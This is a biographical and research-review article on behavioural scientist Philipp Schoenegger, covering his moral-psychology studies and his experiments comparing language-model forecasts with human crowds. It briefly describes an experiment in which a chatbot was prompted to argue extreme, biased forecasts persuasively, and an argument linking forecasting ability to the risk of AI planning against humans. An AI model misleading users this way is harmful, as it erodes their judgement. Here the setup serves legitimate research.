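# Philipp Schoenegger: from experimental philosophy to research on AI forecasting

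## Who is Philipp Schoenegger, and how did he come from philosophy to AI?

Philipp Schoenegger (also spelled Schönegger) is a behavioural scientist who studies how well large language models predict real events, and whether they help people predict them. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as GPT-4 or Claude, trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Schoenegger trained in philosophy and economics, and his early papers are about moral judgement and charitable giving. From 2023 he applied the same methods, mostly online experiments, to AI. The later work has drawn attention because it scores models and people on the same questions about future events, once the outcomes are known.

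Schoenegger did most of this research with co-authors. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists five papers with Peter S. Park, who worked in MIT's physics department when the two began to publish together. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote three of the listed papers, two of them also with Park. Tetlock's forecasting contests gave the field much of its method and the word "superforecaster".

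Schoenegger took his doctorate at the University of St Andrews. The university dates the award for his thesis, Schönegger's *Moral decision-making* (2023), to 12 June 2023, but his London School of Economics staff profile, *Dr Philipp Schoenegger*, gives 2022 as the year he completed the doctorate. A delay between finishing the thesis and the formal award would explain the difference. As a doctoral student he was a Global Priorities Fellow at the Forethought Foundation and at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, both concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources. He was also an Oskar Morgenstern Fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

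He then worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs and studies forecasting contests, before joining LSE as a research officer in its Behavioural Lab. His main affiliation there was the Department of Management. By December 2025 he was publishing from Microsoft AI, which makes the Copilot chatbot. The online bibliography *Philipp Schoenegger* lists papers on how people use Copilot from that month and April 2026.

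### Experimental philosophy and the thesis

Philosophers often rely on claims about what people think or do. In *Experimental Philosophy*, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) describe a movement that tests such claims with scientific methods, most often questionnaires about short invented cases. One of their examples is the claim, often made by philosophers, that most people start out believing that free will cannot exist in a world where earlier causes fix every event. When Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people in 2006, most said that a thief in such a world still steals of his own free will.

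In another example, Eric Schwitzgebel wanted to know whether studying ethics makes people behave better. Instead of using a questionnaire, he checked how often books had gone missing from 32 academic libraries, and found that ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books from other parts of philosophy. Sytsma and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Schönegger and Wagner as a replication of this line of research on ethicists' conduct.

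Schoenegger's doctoral thesis has three chapters of experimental philosophy and three of experimental economics. Theron Pummer, a philosopher, and Miguel Costa-Gomes, an economist, supervised it. St Andrews has embargoed the full text until 25 November 2027, but Schoenegger and his co-authors published or circulated the studies as separate papers.

In the opening study, *What's up with anti-natalists?*, Schönegger (2021) examined who agrees with anti-natalism, the view that having children is morally wrong. He surveyed Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He measured depressive mood, attitudes to risk and the "dark triad" of personality traits: Machiavellianism (cynicism and manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. Participants then rated four anti-natalist arguments or statements from 1 to 5. He excluded 82 of the 276 participants because they could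 not summarise an argument they had just read, which left 194.

Agreement with anti-natalism correlated with psychopathy (0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation), depression (0.54), Machiavellianism (0.49) and, more weakly, narcissism (0.29). It had no detectable link to risk aversion. In a mediation analysis, depression accounted for part of the links with psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Schoenegger repeated the survey in spring 2020, when most US states were in lockdown. Among the 99 people whose responses he could use, the links with psychopathy and Machiavellianism remained, but the link with narcissism disappeared. Overall agreement with anti-natalism did not change significantly.

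These correlations do not show whether anti-natalism is true. They were found among ordinary people, who on average did not agree with three of the four statements. They also do not show what causes what, and Schönegger himself allowed that accepting the view might make a person gloomier. The repeat survey drew on the same pool of people, so it is a weaker check than a fresh sample. He told PsyPost, in *Dark triad personality traits are more common*, that he had not used a validated scale. Schönegger, Maier and Bastos later built one in *Introduction and validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)*, using four preregistered studies with 1,088 participants. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before the results are known.

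The next study was also about population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people or different numbers of people exist. Philosophers in this area often use "reflective equilibrium", which means comparing a general principle with their judgements about particular cases and revising one or the other when they conflict. In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) had 543 people do this online. Participants endorsed principles, including two versions of utilitarianism, and judged specific cases. When their answers conflicted, they could withdraw the principle, change the judgement or leave the conflict unresolved.

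They withdrew the principle significantly more often than they changed the judgement. People who saw the cases before the principles were also less willing to endorse either version of utilitarianism, although the order made no significant difference for the other principles. The theory of reflective equilibrium allows people to revise their principles in light of cases in this way. Trained philosophers might behave differently from these participants.

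### The Bayesian Truth Serum

People who take such surveys on paid sites earn the most per hour by clicking through quickly, and researchers cannot pay them for correct answers about, say, the morality of torture, because there is no answer key. Schoenegger argued in his third study that experimental philosophers had neglected this problem. As a remedy, he proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec had published in 2004 and that economists and marketing researchers already used.

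Participants first answer the question. They then predict what percentage of the others will give each possible answer. Finally the researcher works out which answers turned out more common than the group had predicted, and pays more to the people who gave them. The score for an answer is

information score = log (actual share giving the answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

where the geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. Participants also earn something for accurate predictions.

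Schoenegger illustrated the calculation with an example in which five people say whether John Locke or Mary Astell was the better philosopher. Two of them, or 40%, choose Locke. The five people predict Locke's share as 65%, 30%, 20%, 55% and 30%, which gives a geometric mean of 36.45%. The score for Locke is therefore log₁₀(40 ÷ 36.45), or about 0.04. Astell's share is 60%, compared with a predicted 57.29%, so her score is about 0.02. Both answers were more common than predicted, so a person in the minority can still earn a bonus.

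Prelec's method rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion tend to predict a larger share for it than those who do not. Someone who holds an opinion should therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. This makes their true opinion the answer most likely to prove more common than predicted. Prelec's proof assumes a sample so large that no single answer shifts the totals, and participants who start from the same prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. A five-person example can illustrate the arithmetic, but the proof does not cover a group that small.

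For his own trial, Schoenegger recruited 425 people on the survey site Prolific and analysed the answers of 402. They read seven cases from published work, on topics such as torture, modesty and determinism. He told about half of them that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would get an extra £1. One statistical test showed that the groups answered differently in four of the seven cases, but that test ignores chance variation in the control group's answers. A test that allows for chance in both groups showed a difference in only two cases, and a third test showed none. Schoenegger never told participants how the scoring worked, so any effect came from the instructions and not from the scoring formula.

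Schoenegger and Verheyen tested the 2021 finding again in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, a registered report, which is a format in which reviewers assess the plan before data collection. In a reply posted at Peer Community In, a platform that reviews such plans, they reported no significant difference between using the serum and offering no incentive, and called this a failure to replicate the finding. They reserved judgement on whether social scientists should use the method for ratings of subjective opinions.

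Other evidence is mixed. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found in *Incentives in surveys* (2022) that the serum made no difference in an ordinary survey on health and well-being, but did make people less likely to stick with a pre-selected answer to the well-being questions. In a later experiment with 877 people, participants under the serum admitted to fewer socially undesirable views than those on normal pay, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Schoenegger's criticism of incentives in surveys still has force, but the serum looks like a much weaker solution than it did in 2021.

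### What moves donors

The economic half of the thesis is about charitable giving. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes studied donors who are unsure what they morally ought to do, and this work also circulated as *Charitable Giving under Normative Uncertainty* (Costa-Gomes and Schoenegger, 2023). According to the thesis abstract, donors undervalued expert advice that the experimenters had allocated at random, though the advice could change their donations and reduce their uncertainty.

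In a larger experiment on moral pressure, *Demanding the Morally Demanding*, Grodeck and Schoenegger (2022) gave 2,500 people on Prolific the chance to donate to charity. Some read a moral argument for donating, and some of these also read a sentence that told them, more or less strongly, how much morality demanded of them. In a follow-up with 1,200 people, the material came from the website of Giving What We Can, a non-profit that promotes donations. In both experiments, the argument increased the number of donors and the amounts donated. The researchers found no evidence that a more demanding sentence had any effect, and they advised charities to use moral arguments but leave out the demands.

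In the last study, *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) compared giving to charities that reliably deliver something, such as a soup kitchen, with giving to charities that have a small, hard-to-measure chance of a very large benefit, such as those working to prevent nuclear war. They recruited a representative UK sample of 1,506 people and kept 1,245 after attention and comprehension checks. Participants earned money by completing questionnaires and could give it to real charities. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that optimism, empathy, skill with numbers, attitudes to risk and motives for giving would help to predict participants' choices.

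Almost none of the traits were linked to support for the uncertain charities. The exception was that people with purely altruistic motives, as opposed to those who give for the good feeling it brings, were more inclined to support these charities when they saw just one charity picked at random. A null result can simply mean that a study was too small, but the authors also ran equivalence tests, which for most of the traits ruled out any effect big enough to matter. This makes it one of the more informative null results in the thesis.

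### Language models in place of people

By early 2023, some social scientists were proposing to replace paid study participants, who can answer carelessly, with LLMs, which are cheap and don't get tired. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tested the idea in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. This was Schoenegger's first paper on AI, initially released in February 2023 as "Artificial intelligence in psychology research".

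Park and his co-authors took 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that had tried to reproduce 28 published psychology findings with volunteers in dozens of countries. They preregistered their analysis and put the questions many times to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 family, but could analyse only eight of the studies. In the journal version, they report that the model reproduced three of the eight original findings (37.5%) and the same share of the Many Labs 2 results. The low match with Many Labs 2 is more damaging, because the project had itself failed to reproduce about half of the original findings with human volunteers.

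The other six studies failed because the model gave the same reply on every run or nearly every run, as if there were one correct answer. This happened on questions about politics, economic preferences, judgement and moral philosophy. *Do LLMs diminish diversity of thought?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives one example, in which the model preferred a kiss from a film star to $50 in all 100 runs. Psychologists judge a difference between two groups against the spread of answers within each group, so they cannot run the usual tests when the answers don't vary.

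Not all of the uniform answers were stable, either. In the runs on political values, the model's self-description was conservative 99.6% of the time, but liberal 99.3% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Most of the other uniform answers stayed the same when the order changed. In a follow-up on one of these, varying the demographic details in the prompt did not shift the answer, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to simulate a varied population by giving the model a different persona each time.

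GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and eight studies are a small sample for calculating a percentage, but later research on newer models supports the same conclusion. Murthy, Ullman and Hu, in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared simulated populations with human data in two domains and found that no model matched people's conceptual diversity. They attribute part of the gap to alignment, the training stage that adjusts a model's answers to what raters prefer. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* describes a similar pattern in creativity tests, such as finding new uses for a common object. Answers from a broad range of models, including Gemini, GPT and Llama, resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

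### Forecasts and how to score them

Forecasting avoids a difficulty that had troubled Schoenegger's surveys, because a forecast can be checked against what happens, while an opinion about torture can't be marked right or wrong. He was already an experienced forecaster. In the Federation of American Scientists' interview *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, he estimated that he had made about 6,000 forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Metaculus had made him one of its first Pro Forecasters, a paid group of about two dozen whose scores must be in the top 2% of users. He found forecasting "way more fun than writing papers, to be honest".

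He explained his forecasting method using the question of when Elizabeth II's reign would end. He would start with base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past), in this case how often British monarchs abdicate and how long people of her age tend to live. These might suggest a 20% chance of death in each year. He would then adjust for details such as her good health. He said that simple models never made up more than half of a forecast and that the rest came from reading. He also said that a good record over 18 months might be little guide to the next 40 years.

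Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments, in which people or models give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Tetlock's research on such tournaments found that some people are consistently and unusually accurate. He called them superforecasters, and they now serve as a benchmark themselves. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022 to forecast catastrophic risks.

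The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average it over many questions, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is the no-information baseline that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

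Because the error is squared, forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, with no need for a truth serum. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 100% would worsen it to 0.20, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25. Good calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is therefore not enough for a perfect score. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time averages 0.16 on them, and can do better only by learning enough to move closer to 0% or 100%.

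Combining forecasts also helps, which is known as the wisdom of crowds. If one person says 50% and another 90%, and the event happens, they score 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13. Their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. With squared errors, the mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores, and the gain is larger when people err in different directions. People lose that gain when they copy each other. In a Metaculus tournament on climate tipping points, Schoenegger entered all his forecasts on the first day so that other people's wouldn't sway him. Researchers often use the median, the middle value of all the forecasts on a question, because a few wild guesses barely change it. When he entered language models in tournaments, the human crowd median was the standard they had to beat.

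## How well did language models forecast when he tested them against people?

When an LLM passes a law exam, it may have learned to reason about law, or its training data may have contained the questions and their answers. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, proposed using forecasting to avoid this problem. A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about next month, because nobody knows it yet.

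Schoenegger ran two studies on this principle, both during live Metaculus tournaments, and their results seem to conflict. In the first, GPT-4 did far worse than the human crowd. In the second, which began as the first ended, a group of twelve models that included GPT-4 appeared to do as well as the human crowd.

### GPT-4 on its own

The first tournament ran from July to October 2023 and had 843 forecasters. Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and analysed its answers to the 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the Moon and whether the deposed president of Niger would return to power. They left the other 28 questions out of the analysis because those needed more than a single probability, and the model would have needed help to answer them.

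The researchers started a new chat with GPT-4 for each question. They told it to act as a superforecaster, consider base rates and weigh the reasons on both sides, and they included the background text that Metaculus gave to human entrants. GPT-4 forecast each question only once, while people could update as news came in, so the researchers compared its forecast with the crowd median at the end of the same day, when a typical question had 37 human forecasters.

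GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07, a statistically significant gap. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. It was on the right side of 50% on 22 of them, against 16 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did this badly even though the researchers had included the crowd's median in the prompt for some questions.

GPT-4 also did not do significantly better than the no-information baseline of 0.25, but it may have had some modest skill that the study was too small to detect. There were only 23 questions, and its scores varied so much between them that it would have needed an average of about 0.17 to beat the baseline significantly. The evidence that GPT-4 did worse than the crowd is much stronger.

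Schoenegger and Park suspected that GPT-4's results were due to training on human feedback, which might have made it overcautious and pulled its forecasts towards 50%, but the data did not support this. Another possible explanation was that GPT-4 had no information about events after its training except what the background text provided. They also acknowledged that they had compared a single forecaster with a crowd, and suggested trying a group of models.

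They also concluded that GPT-4's poor forecasting supported the view that the threat of an AI planning in the long term against human interests was "presently low". They reasoned that an AI system whose goals conflict with human wellbeing would be most dangerous if it could plan far ahead, which requires accurate forecasts. They warned against complacency, because AI was advancing quickly, and called for continual monitoring of how well AI systems forecast.

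The argument is reasonable, but it uses accuracy on news questions as a proxy for planning ability. A system could plan well in a setting it has detailed information about, such as a computer network, and still be unable to predict who will govern Niger.

### Twelve models against the crowd

Schoenegger followed up the idea of using a group of models in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), written with Park, Tetlock, the independent researcher Indre Tuminauskaite and the psychologist Rafael Valdece Sousa Bastos. They built an LLM ensemble, which combines the forecasts of different language models into one. Its twelve models included GPT-4 with and without web search, Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2 and several much smaller models. Nine of the twelve had no internet access.

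The 31 yes-or-no questions came from the next Metaculus tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and had 925 human forecasters. Their subjects ranged from the war in Gaza to the price of Bitcoin. The researchers put each question to every model three times within 48 hours of its opening. This produced 1,007 forecasts. Another 109 were missing, mostly because of technical faults or because a model would not answer. Alibaba's Qwen tended to refuse questions about conflict. The ensemble's forecast on each question was the median of the models' forecasts.

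The ensemble scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, with no significant difference. This time the machine score was significantly better than the baseline of 0.25.

A null result alone could not show that the ensemble and the crowd were equally good, so the researchers added an equivalence test, as Schoenegger had done in his charity study. They had not preregistered it. Such a test checks whether the data rule out a difference, in either direction, larger than a margin the researchers have already chosen. Schoenegger and his co-authors used a conventional "medium" effect size, which worked out at 0.081 Brier points, and found the ensemble and the crowd equivalent within that margin.

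A margin of 0.081 is very wide, because the human crowd was only 0.06 better than someone who answers 50% to every question. A calculation from the published figures shows that the data are compatible with the crowd being ahead by about 0.075 or the ensemble being ahead by about 0.06. The researchers also compared the two sets of scores as if they came from separate questions. Matching them question by question would probably have given a more precise estimate.

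### Did the ensemble really catch up?

The scores from the two tournaments look odd side by side.

| Average Brier score | July–October 2023 (23 questions) | October 2023–January 2024 (31 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowd median | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ensemble of twelve models | not tested | 0.20 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ensemble's score in the second tournament was the same as GPT-4's in the first. The models caught up with the human forecasters because the human score was much worse on the new questions. Those questions cannot simply have been harder for everyone, since GPT-4 scored better on them than on the first set. There were so few questions that one or two surprising outcomes can change an average a lot.

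GPT-4 in the first tournament and the ensemble in the second both had an average score of 0.20. Only the ensemble beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, because its scores varied less and there were more questions. This difference in significance therefore doesn't show progress from one study to the next.

The table also raises doubts about whether combining models helped. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both the ensemble and the human crowd. GPT-4 with web search (0.16) and Google's Bard (0.19) also beat the ensemble. The ensemble beat the other nine models, but after correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between it and its members was significant, so the study did not show that it was better or worse than any of them. In the July 2024 preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues had written of a jump in capability from single models to crowds of models,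 but in the journal version they acknowledged that they could not demonstrate one.

The models also leaned towards "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, although only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and his co-authors compared this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people who answer surveys to agree with whatever the question suggests. The models' forecasts also tended to be round numbers, with 38 at exactly 50% and none at 49% or 51%.

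Calibration was poor for most of the models. The researchers grouped forecasts into bins, squared the gap between each bin's average forecast and how often those events happened, and averaged the results, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. A score of zero would be perfect. The ensemble scored 0.041, better than every member except Falcon-180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, which scored 0.027. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but had a calibration score of 0.075. These figures are rough because spreading 31 outcomes over several bins leaves only a handful in each, but they suggest that combining models improved calibration more than accuracy.

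### Criticism and response

The most detailed criticism came from nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024) in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. They argued that 31 questions are far too few to establish which of two forecasters is better, and that most of the models had no way to find recent news. They work for FutureSearch, which develops AI forecasting systems, and they disclosed that much of the company's work would be obsolete if simple uses of LLMs could forecast at a superhuman level.

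FutureSearch also criticized the margin, arguing that by that standard the human crowd would be equivalent to someone who always says 50%. This is slightly unfair to the test, because an observed gap of 0.06 would not have passed it in so small a study. But the criticism is right about the margin, which allows a true gap of that size. FutureSearch also noted that superforecasters' combined forecasts average 0.146 and those of all participants on a public forecasting site average 0.195, so the advantage that made superforecasters famous would fall within the margin too.

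Schoenegger and his co-authors had already thanked two of these critics, Lawrence Phillips and Peter Mühlbacher, in the July preprint for finding a coding error in the equivalence test. The journal version came out in November, two months after the criticism, with more cautious wording. Schoenegger and his colleagues changed their description of the models from "on par with the human crowd" to "statistically indistinguishable" from it, and described the small number of questions as a substantial limitation.

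Schoenegger and his coauthors defended their use of live questions, which had kept the study small. Researchers who use past events can ask many more questions, but they have to trust that the models have not seen the outcomes, and leave out models with internet access. That is a good reason to run a small live study, but it doesn't make the result more precise. The paper's title still says that the ensemble's capabilities "rival human crowd accuracy".

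Other evidence from early 2024 suggests that language models still forecast less accurately than human crowds. Danny Halawi and colleagues built a more elaborate system that searched for news before forecasting. According to figures FutureSearch quotes, it scored 0.179 against the human crowd's 0.149 (lower is better).

### Predicting answers to personality questionnaires

Schoenegger also tested models against academics in their own field. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) used 249 pairs of statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". The task was to guess the correlation between people's answers to the two statements, from −1 to +1. The team included Spencer Greenberg, who founded the research platform used to recruit the lay participants,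 and Lucius Caviola, then at Oxford.

They tested 254 members of the public, 272 academics and graduate students in psychology and related fields, and two LLMs (GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus). They also tested PersonalityMap, a smaller network trained on about a million pairs of this kind.

| | Average error of one person or one run | Correlation of the group's median guesses with the truth |
|---|---|---|
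| Public | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Academics | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 (single run) | 0.91 (single run) |

GPT-4o had a lower average error than about 70% of the individual academics, and Claude 3 Opus than about 95%. But the academics' median guesses on each pair had significantly smaller errors than GPT-4o's and were not significantly different in accuracy from those of Claude 3 Opus or PersonalityMap. On the second measure, even the public did better than both LLMs, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly.

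The researchers suggest that the models have a good sense of how large such correlations usually are, while people are better at judging which pairs are more strongly correlated. For example, a person who guesses 0.99, 0 and −0.99 when the true values are 0.1, 0 and −0.1 makes large errors but gets the order right. Taking the median also improved people's estimates more than the LLMs', because the LLMs' three runs were nearly identical.

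This study lacks the main safeguard of the tournaments because the correlations already existed, so the LLMs might have seen them in training. The researchers could not find the individual figures publicly available, which makes that less likely. Another limitation is that they paid the human participants nothing extra for accuracy. In the 2024 preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues declared that Greenberg and another author, Alexander Grishin, had created PersonalityMap, the system that performed best.

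### AI forecasters in late 2026

All these models are now far out of date, and today's AI forecasters also work differently. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that they usually combine a leading model with a program that takes it through a long research process. GPT-4 in 2023 had one prompt and no access to the news.

Metaculus now runs regular contests between these bots and its Pro Forecasters, the paid group that Schoenegger once belonged to. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots did against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals won. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, and in the summer −0.26, which is statistically a tie. Professionals still took the top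 four places in the summer's individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Wilson's results also bear on Schoenegger's ensemble. In the preprint, he and his co-authors had suggested that the natural next step was to add many more models. But when Metaculus combined all 274 of the summer's bots, the team scored −12.1, far worse than the ten best alone. A median weights weak and strong forecasters equally, so many mediocre bots can outweigh the good ones.

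In September 2026, AI systems finished first and second in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A year earlier, a bot run by Metaculus came 37th of 551 in the summer cup. Even that rank overstates how well it did, since *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it was also 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. De Neufville argued in 2025 that the best LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026, when bots held five of the cup's top ten places, he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He now works with an AI forecasting company.

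The Forecasting Research Institute, Schoenegger's former employer, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI models had probably closed the gap.

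This claim is more open to dispute. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch objects that the superforecasters made their predictions two years ago, on completely different questions from those the AI systems now face. His company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, so he has a commercial interest, but his objection is serious. The institute has to rely on statistical adjustment to get round this difficulty, which also makes Schoenegger's two tournaments hard to compare. Another critique, *The copier line*, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they were given.

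The Metaculus contests avoid Hatch's objection because people and bots answer the same questions over the same period, and their results support the same conclusion. Schoenegger and Park found that a leading model fell far short of a human crowd, which was a fair description of GPT-4 in 2023 but no longer holds for the best systems. The ensemble paper's claim of parity was premature given its own evidence. It is now roughly right for a few carefully built bots, but not for large crowds of bots.

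Schoenegger and Park's reassurance about AI risk is the conclusion that has dated most. They judged the threat of AI making long-term plans against people to be low, partly because GPT-4 forecast so poorly. Language models no longer forecast that poorly, so this reason no longer holds, although forecasting well does not make a system hostile or even a good planner.

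## What helps people and models to forecast better?

In November 2023, while the second tournament was still running, Schoenegger ran an experiment to test whether people forecast more accurately with a language model as an adviser. He later tested whether giving models the human forecast improved their accuracy, and then looked for ways to improve the models themselves.

### An AI adviser for human forecasters

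For *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 people on Prolific. They kept 991 after excluding those who failed an attention check or never talked to their assistant. The team included Tetlock, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Sean Trott of the University of California San Diego. Participants predicted six numbers for the end of December, more than five weeks away. They earned $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won another $100.

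Each participant got one of three chatbots, all in a window that looked like ChatGPT. Two of them ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, and had no internet access. The first was instructed to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates and give a range of uncertainty. The second was instructed to ignore base rates, take an extreme position and make its bias sound reasonable. The control group's chatbot ran on text-davinci-003, the older model that had given such uniform answers in the psychology study, and was instructed not to forecast.

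The researchers could not use the Brier score because the answers were quantities, not probabilities. Instead, they divided each forecast's absolute error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, so that a share index and an exchange rate would count equally. Lower scores are better. They also trimmed extreme errors, since participants could type in any number.

| Average error | Weak assistant (control) | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
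|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles to the dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
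| Without the hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the superforecasting assistant cut the average error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, with no significant difference between them. The question about the hash rate, a measure of the Bitcoin network's computing power, strongly influenced this result. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The biased assistant encouraged very high guesses, which were closer to the truth on this question.

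Without that question, the gains were 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the biased one, as the journal version, *AI-augmented predictions* (2025), also reports. The difference between the two assistants then became statistically significant. The gain over the control group doesn't depend on dropping the question, but the superforecasting assistant's advantage over the biased one does, as the researchers acknowledged, and they had not planned to drop it.

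### Why did a bad adviser help?

When the researchers asked both assistants for direct answers, the biased one did worse on all six questions. Its figure for Mediterranean arrivals was nearly six times the true number, while the superforecasting assistant's was 20% too high. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the help came from the conversation itself, because discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder.

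Another explanation, which fits the data at least as well, is that even the biased assistant helped people get the order of magnitude right. Someone who has no idea how many flights take off in a day can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so advice that is off by half can still help. The paper's appendix supports this explanation, since most of the biased assistant's advantage came from fewer forecasts reaching the limit where the researchers cut off extreme errors.

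The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the control group's assistant was a weaker model than the others and refused to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the study does not isolate the mechanism. Every group had an assistant because the researchers wanted all participants to put in similar effort. The study therefore shows an advantage over people using a weak chatbot, not over unaided people. The researchers thought it unlikely that the assistants made people forecast worse than they would have alone, but could not rule it out.

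### Weaker forecasters, crowds and hard questions

Studies of consultants, call-centre staff and programmers had found that AI helps the least skilled most. Schoenegger and his co-authors expected the same in forecasting, but AI helped more and less skilled forecasters almost equally. This is weak evidence against the usual pattern, because they judged skill from only three short questions. In the control group, the half rated more skilled was not significantly more accurate than the other half, so the questions may not have separated good forecasters from bad ones.

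They also feared that people who consult the same assistant would make the same mistakes, which would weaken the wisdom of crowds. They tested this by comparing the groups' median forecasts, without measuring the spread of forecasts directly. Averaged over the six questions, the error was 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.41 with the biased one. Without the hash rate question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28, so the biased assistant's group went from the lowest error to the highest. The authors concluded that the data were inconclusive.

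The second set of figures is still worrying because, on those five questions, the biased assistant nearly doubled the error of the median forecast, even though it improved the average individual score. This makes sense if it prevented wild guesses, which barely affect a median, while pulling everyone else in the same wrong direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the general danger that when many people privately consult the same authoritative AI adviser, their forecasts can stop being independent even if nobody copies anyone else.

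In the planned analysis, question difficulty did not significantly affect how much an assistant helped. Some control participants had rated the questions for difficulty, and the two they rated hardest were about the hash rate and Mediterranean arrivals. When the researchers excluded the hash rate question, the biased assistant appeared to help less on hard questions, but the only hard question left was the one about Mediterranean arrivals.

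### Showing models the human forecast

In the second study of the silicon crowd paper, Schoenegger and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast the same 31 tournament questions. They asked each model three times for a probability range and took the midpoint as its forecast. They then told the model the human crowd median and asked it to revise its answer if appropriate. In the prompt, they warned that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

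GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Both models made larger revisions when their initial forecasts were further from the human median. When the human median fell inside a model's range, the model usually narrowed that range, which for GPT-4 went from about 18 percentage points to 14. Simply averaging each model's initial forecast with the human median gave better scores, 0.13 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Claude 2, even though the models' own revisions looked sensible.

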